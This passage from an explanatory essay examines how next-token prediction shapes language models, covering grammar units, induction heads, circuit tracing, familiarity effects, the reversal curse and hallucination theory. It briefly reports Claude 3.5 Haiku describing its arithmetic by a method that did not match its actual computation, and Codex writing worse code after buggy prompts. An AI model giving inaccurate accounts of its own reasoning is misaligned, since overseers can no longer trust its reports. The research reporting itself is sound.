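They then compared how many units different phenomena shared. English has several kinds of agreement, including subject with verb ("the keys are"), determiner with noun ("those keys") and pronoun with antecedent ("the girl saw herself"). Phenomena from different kinds of agreement shared an average of 15% to 23% of their units with each other, but only 6% to 8% with phenomena that did not involve agreement. Agreement therefore seems to be a real category inside these models, while some of the linguists' other categories, such as quantifiers, do not. No unit in any model responded to all 67 phenomena, so they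 found no sign of a general grammar module.

Languages also shared some units. In Google's Gemma model, Russian and English shared about 10% of their units for agreement, while Chinese and English shared about 2%. Across 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

To test whether the units matter, Kryvosheieva and colleagues set them to zero and measured BLiMP accuracy on new pairs. It fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for an equal number of random units. The average hides large differences between models:

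| Units set to zero | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Selected units, Gemma | 20.9 points |
| Selected units, Mistral | 12.7 points |
| Selected units, DeepSeek | 0.8 points |
| Selected units, average of seven models | 7.6 points |
| Random units, average of seven models | 1.7 points |

Most of the models, then, keep much of their grammatical ability after losing the units most associated with it. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss information spread thinly over many units, and that they have not established how much the shared agreement units contribute. Some agreement units also respond to changes in meaning. When the researchers replaced words to change the meaning but not the grammar, 13% of the units that responded were also agreement units, which is not far below the overlap between some kinds of agreement. An aviation certifier trying to trace the agreement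 rule to a component would find partial, model-specific evidence here.

Grammar can also appear abruptly during training. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) trained versions of BERT, the fill-in-the-blank model. Filling in a missing verb is easier than predicting it from the preceding words alone, because the words after it may also give clues. Early in training, some attention heads suddenly began to give large weights to pairs of grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. BLiMP accuracy then rose sharply during the same steep drop in the loss.

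To test whether the ability depended on the attention pattern, Chen and colleagues added a loss penalty for attention between grammatically related words. When the penalty applied throughout training, the jump in grammatical ability did not occur. Rewarding the pattern instead helped at first but made the model worse later. Applying the penalty only for the first 3,000 steps improved the model, although the benefit was no longer significant after longer training. The pattern is therefore necessary for grammar in these models, but it seems to compete with other useful things the model could learn. The experiment does not show that models trained to predict the next token go through the same stages.

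### Continuing in the same voice

Text also contains clues to who wrote it and for whom. "Pursuant to clause 4" suggests a contract, and "ngl that film" a casual post. A model that picks up such clues can give better probabilities to everything that follows. If a stands for the kind of source, the ideal prediction is

p(next | text) = Σₐ p(next | text, a) p(a | text)

The network does not have to calculate the two factors separately, but the closer its loss gets to the lowest possible value, the more its output will look as if it did. This is why a base model continues the opening of a sonnet with verse and a badly spelled post with more bad spelling.

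The same inference affects predictions about facts. Suppose that half the texts about Australia's capital are edited reference works, which give Sydney as the capital 2% of the time, and half are casual posts, which do so 18% of the time. With no other clue, the best probability for "Sydney" is 10%. If the prompt contains a spelling mistake that is ten times as common in the posts, the probability rises to 16.5%. If it instead contains a phrase that is ten times as common in the reference works, the probability falls to 3.5%. The wrong answer is almost five times as likely with the first prompt as with the second, even though both ask the same question.

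In 2021, OpenAI found a similar effect in Codex, a model trained to write code. When the prompt contained code with subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. The gap was wider in larger models. This makes sense if training teaches a model to predict text rather than only to write good programs, because a better predictor should also be better at predicting that a careless programmer will make further mistakes.

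Some researchers have built a general account on this behaviour. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed thinking of a language model as a simulator, which can produce many characters without being any of them. Jacob Andreas argued in the same year that a model can represent the likely beliefs and goals of a text's author, because these help to predict the text. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed the idea for chatbots in 2023, using the term role play. They consider a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot claims to have thought of an object. If the user regenerates the chatbot's final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. On their account, the model had not chosen an object at the start, as a person would have, and a range of continuations consistent with the game remained possible.

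In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues described a language model as combining sequences of words according to how words occur together in its training data, without any reference to meaning. On this view, the contract and the casual post differ only in their word statistics, and talk of characters adds nothing. Both views predict that a model will continue in the style of its prompt, so examples of imitation can't show which is right. The simulator view is also hard to refute unless someone specifies the character in advance, because almost any output fits some character. It describes base models best, because post-training favours one kind of answerer over the many in the original text. The role-play view offers little reassurance about safety, since, as Shanahan and colleagues point out, a chatbot with access to e-mail or a bank account can do real harm while playing a part.

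Whichever reading is right, a test score depends on both the model and the style of the prompt. A model may do better on questions that experts have written in clean prose than on questions that customers type in a hurry. An evaluator can easily check this by rewriting the same questions with typing errors or in a casual tone, or by placing them after a few wrong answers.

### How a prompt can teach a pattern

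In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from the prompt without any change to its parameters. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* treats subject-verb agreement as a simple case, since the model uses a subject from the prompt to predict a later verb. More striking cases involve patterns that never appeared in the training text. For example, if a prompt mentions the invented name "Zorvik Plam" and "Zorvik" appears again later, a model will usually predict "Plam" next.

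Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced this kind of copying to a pair of attention heads in different layers. Written with letters for tokens, the pattern is [A][B] … [A], and the heads make [B] more probable as the next token:

1. At the position of B, a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it and adds a record of that token to the residual stream. The vector at B now contains the information "A came before this".
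2. When A appears again, the induction head, which sits in a later layer, forms a query that matches keys containing "A came before this". It therefore gives a large weight to the position of B.
3. The value at that position carries the identity of B, and the head's output raises B's score.

This works for any A and B, because the heads compare tokens in the prompt rather than look up a stored phrase. An ordinary transformer needs two layers to do this, because with only one, the key at B would depend on B alone and could not match a query about A.

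Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there in models of many sizes. A difference of 0.4 means the later token typically gets about one and a half times the probability of the earlier one. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning unless the researchers changed the architecture so that a key could include the previous token.

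The new ability could also make some predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book before and after the change. The model became much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs repeatedly, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head cannot check whether the earlier text was correct, so the model will become more likely to predict a wrong account number in a long e-mail thread each time someone repeats it.

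Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out how gradient descent produces induction heads. Their simplified two-layer transformer was given a list of labelled items and had to give the label of one. They proved that, if the weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, 19 numbers describe all the weights throughout training. In experiments, only three of these ended up large: one links each label to the item before it, one links the final item to the right label, and one outputs that label. The three always emerge in the same order, and the time this takes grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the list roughly quadruples it. The theory covers only a single task and a model with no feed-forward layers, so it explains the mechanism better than it predicts how a commercial model will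 train.

Removing heads gives stronger evidence than watching them appear. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models that had only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They had no such test for their largest models, only evidence that the heads and the ability appeared together. They point out that a third change, such as learning to combine layers at all, could have produced both.

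Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested the removal of attention heads in models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, using sequences that simple copying cannot predict. They arranged random tokens in blocks such as a b c, b c a and c b a, then repeated the blocks in random order. Because a follows c in the second block but b follows c in the third, a head that attended equally to every token that had followed c could not single out the right one to copy. The models still learned to predict the sequences, although these looked nothing like ordinary text.

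Saanum and colleagues found that some induction heads, mostly in later layers, learned to attend to the token from the right kind of block. When they set the output of all induction heads to zero, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the 3-billion model became much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. In the 1.5-billion model, they also removed a single earlier head that attended to the previous token. The induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed c, but it almost completely lost the ability to select the right ones.

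The later induction heads seem to make similar choices in English. One test text mentions San Antonio and its Alamo, then San Francisco and its bridge. At the end of "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San", one later head gave "Antonio" more attention weight than "Francisco", while an early induction head gave the two about equal weight. Saanum and colleagues did not remove heads in this test, so these weights don't show how much either head affected the answer.

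The sequences consist entirely of repetition, so they suit induction heads, which are defined as heads that continue repetitions. Many practical prompts instead give a few worked examples and then a new case whose answer appears nowhere in the text. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a looser version of the same mechanism, which matches similar tokens instead of identical ones, could handle these prompts too. This remains a hypothesis for large models, and even flexible copying cannot supply an answer that the model has to work out.

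## How much reasoning prediction teaches

Text that begins "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" should continue with "Austin". A model could produce that word by recalling a similar sentence from its training text, or by working out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Both methods produce the same word, so pretraining rewards them equally. Someone relying on the model would prefer the second method, because it also works for towns that the training text never mentions together with a state capital.

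### Tracing an answer through the network

In *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, describe a method for telling the two apart. Looking at single neurons, the entries in the wide middle of a feed-forward layer, does not help much because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of the feed-forward layers. It has millions of units called features, and a penalty during training keeps all but a few inactive at any moment. Many features match something a person can name, such as Texas.

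For each prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They hold the attention weights at the values the original model computed, and they add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The contributions to a feature then simply add up, and each is

contribution of s to t = activity of s × strength of the connection from s to t

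Suppose the "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", while the "say a capital" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.4. Multiplying each activity by its connection gives contributions of 1.5 and 0.8, or 2.3 in total. A short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the least influential parts of the graph. The remaining nodes are typically a tenth of the original number but still account for about 80% of the behaviour.

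The graph describes the substitute network, which may work differently from the original. The researchers tested substitutes for a small 18-layer model on prompts that excluded easy cases. Without the correction terms, the best substitute matched the original's top prediction on only half of these prompts. The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis, which they test by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

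### Geography, rhyme and addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. On the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

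The replacement is the most convincing of these tests, because recalling a memorised sentence about Dallas would involve no intermediate step where California could be inserted. But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The model was reasoning in two steps and using a shortcut at the same time, and a correct answer alone would not show how much each contributed.

Researchers used a rhyming couplet to test whether Claude plans ahead. The first line ended in "grab it", and Claude ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended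 its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because Claude does not always plan or because their method missed the plan.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that next-token training makes it hard for a model to learn to choose an ending before writing what leads up to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku can do this over one line of verse, which is much shorter than a story. It had also been through post-training, so this ability does not show that pretraining alone taught it to plan.

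For 36 + 59, the graph had two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and gave a last digit of 5. Combining the two gave 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the standard method of carrying the one, which didn't match the graph.

The feature for 6 and 9 also became active in text that contained no written sum. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where a volume's year of publication is 1959 plus its number. The model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The model has memorised a small addition table, but it applies the table in contexts as different as citations, accounts and astronomical measurements, so memory and reasoning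 are not cleanly separate.

Lindsey and colleagues obtained a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say they chose the published cases because the method worked on them, and that even these capture a small fraction of what the model does. The method also doesn't explain why each head attends where it does, because it takes the attention weights as given. The graphs establish that the model sometimes computes an answer through general intermediate steps, but they can't show how often it does so.

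### What the model learned it from

Another way to distinguish recall from reasoning is to find the training documents that made an answer more probable. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Retraining a model without each document would take far too much compute, so they estimated each document's influence from gradients. Roughly, a document has a positive influence if changing the parameters to make it more probable also makes the model's answer more probable. They scored 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, against 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones for each model.

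The answers to 55% of the factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential documents for the smaller model, and 30% did for the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The influential documents for these questions often demonstrated the method instead. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line through two points, the larger model's top 100 documents included an explanation or program for calculating slopes. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers differed.

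The sample covers only a small part of the pretraining text, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it that contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unlikely, partly because they found intermediate results for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions in sampled documents that had little influence. They also chose tasks that the models already got right at least 80% of the time. Their result shows how a model succeeds at familiar kinds of mathematics. They do not claim that its reasoning is independent of how common a problem is.

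If models learn procedures from text, developers could include more procedures in the training data. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training a model first on abstract procedural data improves its later pretraining on language, code and mathematics. But a model that learns procedures from examples should learn the common ones best.

### When the right answer is improbable text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, predicted such a dependence from the training task itself. Autoregression is another name for generating text by repeated next-token prediction. They start from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an output, given an input, as

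P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The last factor is how probable the output would be as ordinary text. When only one output is correct, this factor should not matter, because the first factor is zero for every wrong answer. But a trained network's estimates are never that exact, so the output's probability as ordinary text can still affect which answer the network gives.

One of their tests used rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted" when decoding a message that said some people's names "were chanted for security reasons". Suppose the model's decoding gives "chanted" a weight of 0.9 and "changed" 0.05, but "changed" is 50 times as probable in such a sentence. Multiplying gives 0.9 for "chanted" and 2.5 for "changed", so the wrong word has a probability of 74%. If the model decoded more accurately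 and gave "changed" a weight of only 0.001, the probability of the error would fall to 5%.

The tests used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, without written reasoning, so they are now a historical record.

| Task | More familiar case | Less familiar case |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list of words | 97%, answer is a probable sentence | 53%, answer is improbable |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | 83%, answer is probable | 2%, answer is improbable |
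| Writing in Pig Latin | 42%, commonest variant | 23%, rare variant |
| Decoding shift ciphers | at least 50%, shifts of 1, 3 and 13 | under 3%, all other shifts |

The ciphers isolate the effect of familiarity especially well. A shift of 12 is no harder to decode than a shift of 13 (rot-13), but people use rot-13 to hide spoilers online, and it is over 100 times as common in web text. A person who had decoded one message by counting back through the alphabet could decode the other too. When GPT-4 failed on a rare shift, it often produced a well-known quotation. It decoded one message about a university professor as "To be or not to be".

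McCoy and colleagues claim that unfamiliar tasks and improbable answers are harder for these models, not that they are impossible. Written reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy on the ciphers, but the same pattern remained. The researchers also note that people do better on practised tasks and read probable sentences more easily, though they suspect the effect is weaker in people. Claude 3 did well on some rare cipher shifts, which suggests it had learned something closer to a general method.

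### Models trained to reason

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was an early test of whether further training removes the effect. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write a chain of thought before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1 did far better than earlier models on rare tasks. It correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters.

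But its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Sorting words into reverse alphabetical order was no harder for it than normal sorting, but a gap reappeared when every word in the list began with the same letter. It was equally accurate on first-letter and second-letter acronyms, but the second-letter ones were still harder and took far more tokens. A user who limits the length of the model's reasoning might therefore see the gap in accuracy return.

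Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these tests on the leading models of 2025 and 2026, so the nearest evidence comes from related tasks. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o on the Atbash cipher, which reverses the alphabet and is rarer than a simple shift. Most models scored near zero on more complex ciphers. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that better instructions helped most on uncommon shifts, perhaps because they explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, some of the failures happened because the models did not apply a method they could follow when told.

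Tasks that no training text describes should be the hardest for models. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) tested models on randomly generated languages, and the models did worse than simple statistical baselines.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure languages, GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 11.2%, when it could run its program and revise it up to five times. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, has about 340 times as many projects tagged Python as Brainfuck, the most common of the five languages.

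The gap is very large, but it is weaker evidence about familiarity than the cipher results. Rot-12 is inherently no harder than rot-13, but the inventors of these languages made them difficult on purpose. Brainfuck has eight commands and no ordinary variables, so a human programmer who had just read its manual would also do far worse in it than in Python.

### Facts learned in one direction

Because models depend on their training text, they can also fail to make an inference. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described one such failure, which they called the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33%. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise when asked for her son.

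The training text might have contained more sentences in one direction. To rule this out, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, for example that a fictional person had composed a fictional piece of music. When asked who had composed the piece, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one.

The loss explains why this can happen. When the text reads "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", training adjusts the parameters so that "Tom Cruise" as input raises the score of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as output. That step does not make "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as input raise the score of "Tom Cruise". The models could reverse a fact when it appeared in their prompt, where self-attention can connect the two names directly. They were therefore capable of this inference, but did not make it during training.

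Later work found several ways to reduce the reversal curse. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues trained models on reversed text as well as ordinary text, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw inferences from facts in its prompt and added those inferences to the fine-tuning data, which also helped. The same year, Shen Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked words throughout a text instead of always predicting the next one. It was better than GPT-4o at supplying the previous line of a poem, although GPT-4o was much better at supplying the next line. The curse therefore seems to come from the direction of training, not from transformers themselves. Developers can correct it for facts that matter, but only if they anticipate the reversed questions.

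### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

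Models that write out their reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did better on medium-sized puzzles than their counterparts that don't, but their accuracy fell to zero above a certain puzzle size. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution method made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted these results as evidence of a limit on the models' ability to reason.

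Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Claude as a co-author. He objected that the largest Hanoi puzzles need more moves than the models had room to write. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross by boat under certain restrictions, have no solution. These were the puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and the test counted them as failures by the model. When he asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they did well.

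The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct and invalidates the results for those sizes. The objection about length is weaker. If a move takes ten tokens to write, 13 discs need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the Apple team allowed, but ten discs need only about 10,000. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments in July 2025 and let the models solve the Hanoi puzzle in stages. The models still had difficulty at around eight discs (255 moves), but they succeeded on solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs.

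Even a model that understands the method may fail to carry it out. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong and never corrects its mistakes would complete the ten-disc puzzle only 36% of the time. The models wrote programs that solved the puzzle, so they knew the procedure, but their failed move lists show that they could not execute it reliably by writing out each step. Whether reasoning means knowing a procedure or executing it is partly a matter of definition, but someone choosing a model for a job can ask which one the job requires.

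One of Apple's results survives both objections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write out the 31 moves for the five-disc Tower of Hanoi but failed a solvable river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river-crossing examples are rare on the web, the same explanation that McCoy and colleagues gave for models' poor performance on rare ciphers.

### Scores in late 2026

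Most of these tests are now far too easy for current models. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved.

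ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but the best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing context, it scored 99.9%.

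Such scores make it hard to argue that these systems only repeat familiar text, but they don't show how much the models learned from next-token prediction. Developers then train the models with reinforcement learning, which may add abilities or make existing ones more reliable. The models also write long chains of thought, which provide serial steps that a single pass lacks, and some can use tools. The same model's two ARC results differ by 37 points, so the software around it accounts for a large part of the higher score. To isolate the effect of prediction, an evaluator would have to test the base model alone, but OpenAI has not released Astra's.

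### Why uneven ability makes failures hard to foresee

The evidence that models infer is compatible with the evidence that they depend on familiar text. Lindsey and colleagues showed that a model can reach an answer through general steps, and McCoy and colleagues showed that a model's accuracy can still depend on how common the task or answer is. A model could use a general procedure for small sums and a remembered phrase for the next question, or it could use both on the same question, as in the Dallas example.

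The balance can also shift as models grow. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, compared the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on multiplications with how often the same numbers occurred in a large collection of web text. The correlation fell from 0.27 for the smallest model (half a billion parameters) to 0.04 for the largest (72 billion). The mistakes changed too. A small model gave 42 for 1 × 21, as if it had recalled the wrong entry in a table. A larger one gave 1,006 for 34 × 29 instead of 986, which looks more like a carrying error.

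But a model that uses a procedure can still make errors. Sato measured the largest problem size up to which a model gets every case right. Told to give only the answer, GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied all 15,876 pairs of numbers up to 126, but gave 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. It also said that 11000 contains an odd number of 1s, although it can write complex programs for simulating fluids. These results apply to one exact wording and to a model without a calculator. Written reasoning did not always help, since the version that reasons before answering often misjudged whether a short string of brackets was balanced.

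A language model that can do a hard task may still fail an easy one. With people, examiners can usually infer the easy skill from the hard one. For example, nobody needs to check that an engineer who can write a fluid simulation can count the 1s in a five-digit string. Random tests may also miss a model's gaps. The largest Qwen2.5 model was right on 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99, so a random test of 100 products would have about a one in four chance of finding no errors.

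A user could try to predict failures from how common a task is in the training text, but developers of closed models do not publish that text. A task's difficulty for people is not a reliable substitute. A cipher with a shift of 12 is about as hard for a person as one with a shift of 13, so a user in 2023 who saw GPT-4 succeed on a shift of 13 would have had no reason to expect it to fail on a shift of 12.

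## Why prediction produces confident falsehoods

Models often don't express doubt when they are likely to be wrong, which makes failures that nobody can foresee more harmful. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Each of these answers was a hallucination, a plausible falsehood that a model produces in confident language. Researchers define the term differently. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that most definitions assume some source of truth without naming it. That source is the real world for a quiz question, but it may be the document being summarized for a summary. Kalai and colleagues avoid the dispute because their mathematics works for any division of plausible texts into valid ones and errors.

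Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, is separate from accuracy. A model that got every question wrong but assigned each answer 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

Some hallucinations repeat falsehoods in the training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that removing every falsehood from that text would not eliminate hallucinations. Their simplified setting left out prompts and answers such as "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) includes both and derives the result from a more general theorem.

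### Generating valid text and recognising it

The theorem compares generating text with the simpler task of deciding whether a given text is valid. It divides all the plausible texts on some subject into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. Half the items in the classification test come from the same error-free source as the training text, and the other half are drawn uniformly at random from E. Any language model can be used to classify these items because it assigns every text a probability. A text is classified as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise.

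Theorem 1 states that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error, and err_iiv is the share of the exam it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The model can fail an exam item in two ways, and both imply errors in generation:

- It may accept an error as valid. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the exam, but the model generates an accepted one with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
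- It may reject valid texts because it gives them low probabilities. Suppose such texts make up 30% of the source, and so 15% of the exam. A model that matches its source also generates low-probability texts about 30% of the time. Few of these can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

The term |V|/|E| allows for those few valid texts and is small when errors far outnumber them. The term δ measures how far the model departs from its source, as the difference between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often they occur in the source.

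Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date and gets half the exam wrong. Since |V|/|E| is 1/364 and δ is zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a number s, then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to one. They show that δ is the size of the slope of the training loss with respect to s at s = 1. If δ is not zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training tends to make that change.

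A model can avoid errors by giving up this match. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. But if its source always gave a date, δ would be 1 and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

### Birthdays, capitals and spelling

Kalai and colleagues apply the theorem to arbitrary facts, which cannot be worked out from a pattern. They use Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Turing's method estimates that about 20% of further mentions would concern people who do not appear in the sample. The model can only guess these people's birthdays, and a guess is right once in 365 times. A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Most of these errors concern people the text never mentioned, since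 the model may well have memorised the dates it saw once.

The full result, Theorem 3, holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of examples, and |E| is the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest number, if questions differ). The third term allows for chance in the sample and can pull the bound well below sr. With sr = 20% and δ = 0, the lower bound on the error rate is 19% for a billion birthday examples but only 7.7% for a million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is barely above sr for large N, so nobody can raise the bound much.

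Country capitals occur repeatedly in training text, so sr is zero and the minimum error rate under the formula is also zero. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can recognise a misspelling it has never seen, and its exam error is low.

Other errors come from a model that is badly suited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, probably because it receives the word as a few tokens instead of as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out the letters one by one before counting, gets the right answer. References to books and articles don't fit the theory as well. Authors publicise their work, so most titles should appear several times and sr should be low, yet invented references were among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a network stores titles less reliably than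 a database does.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Because the exam draws errors uniformly from E, the theorem's guarantee depends on which errors E contains. Suppose E also contained 3,276 impossible birthdays, such as dates in a thirteenth month, to which the model gives no probability. The threshold would fall to 1/3,640, and the model would accept all 365 real dates and reject the impossible ones. The guaranteed minimum error rate would drop to 10%, although the model would still be wrong 99.7% of the time. The theorem would still be true, but it is informative only if E contains errors the model might make.

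Theorem 3 also assumes that the right answer to each question is random and independent of all the others. Few real facts are that arbitrary. A person's name gives clues to their nationality, and their career gives clues to their age. Such clues reduce the error rate, but not always by much. Someone who worked out the month of a birthday would still guess the day wrong about 29 times in 30.

The assumption that the base model is calibrated has reasonable support. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that base models, even the smallest, were calibrated about the meaning of their answers when they answered without a chain of thought. It did not directly measure δ, which concerns how often a model generates certain texts.

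Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predictions on data they controlled. They first used film facts to train simple models that predict each item from the one before it. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. They then fine-tuned small transformers on invented biographies and repeated some of the examples to make the models overconfident about them. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer to today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, so an independent replication would be useful.

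*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that the miscalibration caused by privacy-preserving training increased hallucination. Miao and Kearns had reduced hallucination with a different kind of miscalibration, which shifted probability towards facts the model had learned well.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. If true statements are rare among plausible ones and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, they show that any model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. A larger training set cannot prevent this while the model continues to innovate. However, the equal-likelihood assumption ignores what a model could infer. A model that infers that Austin is the capital of the state containing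 Dallas has grounds to give "Austin" a higher probability than other cities, even if no training text mentions Austin and Dallas together.

### Abstaining and looking things up

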